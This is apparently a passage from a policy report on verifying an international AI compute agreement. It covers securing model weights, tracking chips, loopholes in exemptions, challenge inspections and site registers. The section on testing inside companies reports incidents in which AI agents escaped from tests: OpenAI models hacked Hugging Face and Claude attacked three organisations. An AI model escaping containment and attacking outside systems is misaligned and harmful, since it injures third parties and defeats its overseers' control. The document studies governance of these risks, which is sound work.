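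*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) discusses tying weights to particular chips, or building them permanently into the silicon. Inspectors could then count copies by counting chips. But a factory needs the weights as a file before it can build them into a chip, so inspectors would still have to find out what happened to the file.

#### Deposit with a neutral holder

An owner could also place weights in escrow, where a third party holds them and uses or releases them only on agreed terms. The holder could test the deposited model for dangerous abilities, and inspectors could compare its fingerprint with that of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar comparison to confirm that the model a country submits for testing is the one it has trained or deployed.

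The owner would need to know that the holder could not misuse the weights. NVIDIA has published a design in which a developer keeps exclusive control of its weights while the model runs on a customer's premises. The same approach might let a neutral country host a model without being able to read it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses dividing a model's parameters among several parties, so that each has only some of them. But if the owner already has the complete file, distributing the parts does not delete that copy.

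A group could avoid this problem by dividing the model before training starts. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which participants train and run a model together, but none of them ever has all the weights. The pieces also change over time, so pieces collected at different moments do not form a working model. The scheme has a commercial purpose, since participants can earn money from the model only if nobody can take a full copy. Rival governments could adopt something similar for a joint project, but it would not help with models they had already trained separately.

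### Why chips still matter

A copied model must be loaded onto chips before anyone can use it. Each H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. Fifteen would leave some memory for the model's working data and still be below the 16-chip threshold for monitoring in the proposed agreement to prevent premature superintelligence. By contrast, Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

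Fifteen chips can run the model, but only on a small scale. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip in a large data centre produces about 2,000 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that rate, 15 chips could support 600 AI agents if each agent needs 50 tokens a second, while a data centre with 200,000 chips could support 8 million. The 15 chips would probably support fewer than 600 because a small cluster has so little spare memory.

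Six hundred agents might be enough for a serious cyberattack, but not to match the research of a rival that uses millions. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" with about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. If DeepSeek obtained a copy of that model, it could still do far less research with it than OpenAI.

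Tracking chips therefore limits what an owner can do with a hidden copy, even if nobody finds the copy. It restricts running a model much less than training one. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. That shortage might prevent DeepSeek from training the model, but 16,000 chips would be plenty to run a copy of someone else's.

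### Smaller models and open weights

A developer can reproduce some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a second model, which may be much smaller, on the first one's answers. At one byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 30 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. A distilled model of that size would probably be less capable than the original, but tracking large clusters would do little to restrict its use.

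Distillation needs only a model's answers, so even perfect security around the weights doesn't prevent it if customers can use the model. Gekker and colleagues treat this as an open problem for the secure weight module. American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling American models to develop Kimi K3. Transformer points out that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

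A safe harbour for a model's weights is pointless once they have been openly released, because anyone can download a copy. Chinese developers have tended to release their weights. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop weights from spreading if the owner had shared them only with a small group, but could not easily verify that no one in the group had passed them on.

Governments could try to monitor how people use models instead of where the weights are. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to do this and found that 15 relied on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Ansari also warns that developers can increasingly compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, beyond the reach of the cloud companies that would do most of the monitoring.

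### One vault or several

A single vault needs only one set of guards, locks and inspectors, but it puts everything in one place. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres that train leading models as an "unprecedented concentration of value" because they hold algorithms and training data as well as weights. One successful theft could expose all of a developer's work, and one missile could destroy the only copy.

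Keeping more copies of the weights reduces the risk of losing them all but increases the risk of theft. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of destruction each year, independently of the others. Using three sites instead of one raises the yearly chance of at least one theft from 2% to about 6%, but cuts the chance of losing every copy from 2% to less than one in 100,000. But in a war the risks would not be independent, as the strikes on Amazon's data centres showed, so an owner might want to keep one location secret.

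Backups are also very cheap compared with the weights they protect. IAPS puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. If replacing them would cost $500 million, a 2% annual risk of losing the only copy is an expected loss of $10 million a year, while a drive that could hold a backup costs a few hundred dollars. If a promise not to attack the vault cut the risk to 0.5%, the expected loss would still be $2.5 million a year. A safe harbour can remove an owner's reason to bury a whole data centre, but probably not the reason to keep a spare copy elsewhere. A data embassy would be a tempting place for one because the host country's officials could not search it.

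Inspectors who found an undeclared copy would have trouble telling whether it was a backup or preparation for forbidden work, since the file would be identical in either case. A copy on a drive in a safe with no AI chips nearby would be less alarming than one on a running cluster, though the owner could take the drive to a cluster later.

An agreement could let owners declare a few encrypted backups and protect those too. In the owner's choice model, the owner loses 75 if the declared site loses protection. If a secret backup is worth 4 to the owner after the cost of hiding it, a chance of discovery above about 5% deters the owner from keeping one. If declared backups reduce that value to 1, a chance just above 1% is enough. Even that chance of discovery may be hard to achieve for an object the size of a paperback, and declared backups would not satisfy an owner who wanted the extra copy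 for forbidden work.

Commercial models could not stay in a single vault, because their developers serve customers from many data centres. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs its models on several kinds of chip and had partnerships with all three major cloud companies by November 2025. The weights are only as secure as the least secure site that holds them. A vault is more realistic for an unreleased model used only for research, which may also be the model that rivals fear most.

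## Writing exemptions that do not reward evasion

An agreement cannot stop an owner from copying model weights, but its exemptions affect how easily the owner can gather hidden chips to run the copies. Negotiators will have to exempt some sites, because no government will open every military server room to a rival and no inspectorate could visit every university that owns a few AI chips. Evidence from banking, smuggling and arms control suggests some rules for writing exemptions, though all of them have drawbacks and some conflict with one another.

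### Protection in return for access

Protection from attack should last only as long as inspectors can enter the site. In the owner's choice model, a zone closed to inspectors attracted forbidden work as well as permitted work. An AI developer that wanted protection would register its data centre and let inspectors install meters and cameras. It would lose the protection if it switched them off or refused inspectors entry.

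In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10%, and preferably less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the 10% limit for a cluster of 100,000 would be roughly $310 million. The owner may care more about losing secrecy than about the expense.

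The best objection is that the owner reveals secrets at the first visit and cannot take them back, while the rival makes a promise that it could break later in a crisis. Both countries could open their sites at the same pace, but one with few data centres would still have less to lose than one with many.

### Which chips count, and from when

The Soviet Union moved tanks past the Urals before it signed the treaty, which reduced the number it had to destroy. To prevent a similar move, an AI agreement should count holdings as of a date before the talks become public. Suppose a government's companies had received 500,000 AI chips by that date. The government would have to show inspectors 500,000 chips, or prove that the missing ones had been exported or destroyed. If it had moved 30,000 to a bunker during the talks, the count would be 30,000 short.

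This requires good records, and smuggled chips have few. Some companies will also have scrapped chips in good faith before anyone told them to keep proof. A stronger objection is that no cutoff date will be early enough, because researchers have discussed AI agreements in public for years and a government could already be stockpiling. An earlier date would catch more of those chips but rely on worse records.

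The agreement also has to cover every country that could host a large cluster. Some tax evaders moved their deposits to havens that had no treaty with their home country, and Chinese companies rented abroad the chips they could not import. Members should therefore count the chips their companies rent abroad as well as those they own, and inspectors' rights should override the immunity of any data embassy that holds AI chips.

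Wide coverage is slow to negotiate. Each country that joins makes the remaining outsiders more attractive as hosts, so the last few could demand large concessions. Waiting for them might delay the agreement until it is useless. But few companies make advanced chips, so members could start without the holdouts and refuse to supply them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft MIRI published in November 2025, takes this approach. It also suggests a way to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but would have difficulty joining as a state. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through a three-way arrangement with the United States, and an AI agreement could use a similar arrangement.

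### Small holdings that add up

A small-quantity exemption needs to limit both the amount at each site and the total an owner can hold under it. If the agreement exempts any site with up to 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could hold 16,000 across 1,000 exempt sites, at a cost of about $500 million.

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, the most that its draft would allow for training a new model. If 1,000 exempt sites of that size worked together with no loss of efficiency, they would finish in about 17.5 hours. At a tenth of that efficiency they would need about a week, and at a hundredth, 73 days.

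Ansari calls this kind of evasion "compute structuring", after the way money launderers split deposits to stay below banks' reporting limits. In Ansari's example, a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors have to monitor small clusters too if developers can pool them.

Capping each owner's total exempt hardware is a cheaper alternative to monitoring every small cluster. If the cap were 64 H100-equivalents, counting rented chips and those of any company the owner controls, someone who wanted 16,000 would need 250 nominal owners, any of whom might reveal the scheme. A second cap, on each country's total, would apply even if a government created the nominal owners itself. To enforce the caps, officials could require banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil,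 Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for data traffic typical of distributed training, though a skilled cheat might disguise it.

The drawback is that small users would have to register chips that the exemption was supposed to free from paperwork. Ansari also quotes a sceptic who makes a more basic objection, that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which nobody could govern without controlling computing in general. For now, capping specialised chips requires much less control, because only a few factories make them. The objection will become stronger if developers learn to train leading models on ordinary graphics cards.

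### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is detailed enough to test against these rules.

| Subject | What the draft provides | Where it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | Owners register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the agreement taking effect | Owners can hide chips before the deadline |
| Small clusters | Exempt if owners do not pool them, rotate them among sites or use them for banned training | No cap on the total |
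| New chips | Officials track them from the factory to a declared cluster | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Existing models | Further training limited to 10²³ calculations | Anyone with a copy can still run it |
| Sensitive sites | More automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors | A military site could shelter forbidden work |
| Suspect sites | Inspectors enter within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | The United States or China can block any inspection |

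The draft addresses pooling by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. A thousand small sites that trained a model together would therefore be a single illegal cluster. The draft also forbids owners from breaking up a cluster to avoid registration and restricts research into distributed training.

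However, an inspector who visited one of those sites before training began would see 16 chips and no violation. The draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, because MIRI expects few loose chips to remain once governments have registered the larger clusters. This is plausible for honest countries, since most AI chips are in a few large data centres. But a government that planned to cheat could set aside some of its existing chips before anyone counted them. A total cap would give inspectors grounds to act before the government used those chips.

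The starting date is another weakness. Under MIRI's timetable, monitoring begins on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the smallest clusters may take two years. MIRI acknowledges that working in stages could give governments more chances to hide chips. Its plan to collect several years of sales records would partly substitute for an earlier baseline date, if the records were complete.

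The draft allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities when there is credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the rules, and normally only after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. It does not promise outright to spare registered data centres, but MIRI presents freedom from such attacks as a reason to join, so a country that complied would have something close to a safe harbour.

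A member that suspects a violation first asks for an explanation, which the other government must give within five days. The member can then request an inspection, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site while the inspectors wait to enter. But the agreement's Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of a hidden cluster on its own territory. The other would still have spies and satellites, but without an inspection it might have to choose between tolerating a suspected project and attacking it.

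### Inspecting sites that nobody declared

MIRI modelled its inspections of suspect sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared factories and weapons sites. According to the American Chemical Society, a member can also request a challenge inspection of any location in another member country, declared or not.

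The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule is almost the reverse of MIRI's. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the full Executive Council vote to stop it (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Council has 41 members, so a suspect government would need the support of at least 31 to block an inspection. An AI agreement led by two rivals could adopt the same principle by letting each order a limited number of inspections each year that the other cannot veto.

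#### Managed access

The host of a challenge inspection can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation. It can cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, but it must then help them investigate the suspected violation in some other way. At a military computing centre, for example, the host might cover the screens and labels while inspectors count AI chips.

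Cankaya proposes a more automated version, which builds on the log of digital fingerprints that could also help guard model weights. Inspectors would pick random samples of the logged work. Isolated computers inside the facility would examine the samples and release only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the work included banned training.

An undeclared site would have no such log, so inspectors could establish that AI chips were present but not what they had been used for. The agreement should therefore treat an undeclared cluster above the size limit as a violation, whatever the owner says it was for.

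#### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 24 years, despite repeated chemical attacks in Syria. One attack, on the town of Douma in April 2018, killed about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) later described such a request as a step into uncharted territory. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent by requesting one.

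The voting rule is unlikely to be the reason, since it makes inspections hard to block. Trapp's account of the OPCW suggests a better explanation. Members can choose between formal procedures and quiet consultation, and the organisation long avoided even the word "non-compliance" for administrative failures because it might cause political hostility. A challenge inspection is a much more serious accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused appears innocent. The request may also reveal what the accuser's spies know, and the accused can respond with a request of its own. In Syria, governments relied instead on special missions to investigate the attacks.

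Some members may have obeyed the Convention because they feared a challenge inspection, but nobody can measure that. Governments are reluctant to use their right to request one, so it probably deters less each year.

An AI agreement could make these inspections less of an accusation by requiring each side to carry out a fixed number every year. If China had to choose ten American buildings annually, a visit prompted by a spy's report would look like the other nine. The main value of the quota would be to hide the source of a good tip, since random visits would rarely find anything. If one of 1,000 possible buildings held a hidden cluster, ten random visits would have a 1% chance of finding it.

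Regular visits would be expensive and would disrupt innocent businesses. The more serious objection is that rivals would use them to spy, and managed access can reduce that risk but not remove it. A government with a hidden cluster might also refuse entry if the penalty for refusing was lighter than the penalty for being caught, so the penalty for refusing should be at least as severe.

### Military and research exemptions

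The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and models rather than chips, but negotiators might be tempted to copy two of its exemptions into a compute agreement. The first excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" prevents a company from escaping the rules for a commercial product by finding one military customer. But any military exemption in a compute agreement would let a government remove a cluster from the count by assigning it to the army, much as Moscow assigned tanks to the navy.

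The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter test, which counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose. Under a similar test for compute, a military label could reduce the detail inspectors saw only if the cluster's size and equipment matched its stated use. For example, a cluster of 50,000 linked training chips declared for processing army payrolls would not qualify.

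Military work should also stay out of sites that other countries have promised to spare. In Bosnia's safe areas, even minor military use gave the attackers an excuse. An owner could put military customers in separate buildings and let inspectors check the protected buildings' customer lists, but would then have to pay for spare capacity twice. The best objection is that separation gives the owner a reason to hide the military buildings, so clusters in those buildings should count towards a country's total even if they receive no protection.

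#### The dispute over testing inside companies

The AI Act's second exemption covers research and testing before a product reaches the market. Its limits became disputed in 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests. OpenAI revealed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October.

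According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

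One argument for applying the Act is that the exemption ends when a model escapes, but then a company would have no duty under these rules until the harm had begun. The other is that the company must assess risks during research. That duty would start before the test, but the exemption would then cover much less than some companies assumed.

An agreement to prevent dangerous training could not wait until something escaped, and most dangerous training begins as research. Limiting the exemption by the amount of compute would avoid disputes over whether a project is research or commercial. MIRI's draft leaves training runs below 10²² calculations unmonitored, whether or not anyone intends to sell the result. However, some harmless research would need permission, and the limit will become too high if better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

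### Late declarations

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If regulators punished them as severely as a company that had concealed an escape, other developers would have less reason to report incidents. Similarly, owners of undeclared chips would have less reason to declare them if they faced the same penalty as owners who kept theirs hidden.

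Many late declarations are innocent. Trapp reports that almost a third of the initial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention were still missing at the end of 1999, more than two years after it took effect. Many governments had underestimated the work or lacked the necessary laws, and the United States was late with its own industry declaration. Treating every delay as cheating would have caused a political crisis over paperwork. The OPCW instead sent officials to help, and they sometimes collected declarations on the spot.

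A dishonest owner needs a financial reason to declare. Suppose discovery would cost the owner 100, the chance of discovery is 30%, and secrecy is worth 10. Staying hidden then costs 20 on average, so the owner will declare only if the charge for declaring late is less than 20. If the charge starts at 5 and rises by 5 every three months, it reaches 20 after nine months, when hiding becomes at least as attractive. MIRI suggests going further and paying people to hand over their chips, or offering cheap electricity to those who move them to a monitored site.

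Rewards for informants would make hiding riskier. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people received $83 million.

The objection to leniency is that it rewards people who broke the rules, and some owners may delay declaring because they expect an amnesty. The offer of leniency should therefore end as soon as inspectors ask about a site, and owners who declare late should face extra inspections for some years.

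### How a site loses its protection

Owners will hesitate to rely on a promise that a rival can cancel whenever it suspects something. Cankaya gives the example of a digital fingerprint that doesn't match the owner's records, which may mean the owner cheated but could also result from a software fault or a cosmic ray. If every mismatch counts as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement. But cheating becomes safer if owners can always blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough checks that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

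For a data centre, inspectors might repeat the failed check, examine more records, search the building and then publish a finding. The site would stay protected until the finding was published. The best objection to any fixed procedure is that it gives a cheat time to finish the forbidden work. One remedy is to switch off the disputed chips while inspectors watch. Barnett regards a verified shutdown as a last resort because the owner loses the chips' economic value, so the accuser should pay compensation if the alarm was false.

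An agreement also needs a way to decide when a site loses its protection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, technical staff establish the facts and governments decide whether they amount to a violation. Trapp thinks the OPCW managed compliance well until the attacks in Syria, when its members divided along political lines. The Arms Control Association has urged the members to specify which rights a violator would lose. An AI agreement could suspend a site's protection automatically after an adverse finding unless a large majority of members objected. But a mistaken finding would then expose the site to attack, so before protection ends, the owner should lose access to new chips and have a last chance to shut the cluster down.

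### A list that inspectors and attackers can both use

Making protection conditional increases the risk that attackers will use the register to choose targets, because an owner who loses protection cannot make the disclosed address secret again.

MIRI's draft favours the inspectors. Its register would include each cluster's location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. The United States and China would receive everything the inspectors collected. MIRI also wants chips concentrated in fewer places, partly because that makes them easier to disable. This may deter cheating, but it could also give owners who fear a false accusation a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

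The list reveals little about the largest data centres, which rivals can usually find already from public sources and satellite images. Listing small, buried or military sites is more dangerous because a rival may not know where they are, but these are also the sites inspectors gain most from having listed.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this in the 1991 START I treaty by exchanging coordinates and site diagrams under a classified agreement. That kept the details from the public and other countries but gave them to each side's most likely attacker. Each could accept that risk because its nuclear forces could retaliate. A country without such forces would take a greater risk by sharing the same details.

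Digital fingerprints might allow a compromise. An owner with 200 sites could write an entry for each, add a long random number to each entry so that nobody could guess its contents, and give inspectors only the entries' fingerprints. Every month, inspectors would pick five at random, and the owner would reveal those entries and open the sites. If a rival found an unknown building full of AI chips, the owner would have to produce an entry that matched one of the original fingerprints or admit that the site was undeclared.

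The owner could not add a site to the list after someone discovered it, and the rival would not receive 200 targets on the first day. However, inspectors learning five locations a month would know all 200 after 40 months, and the rival could learn some sooner by asking about buildings it suspected. An owner who expected a war within that time might still leave the most valuable site off the list.
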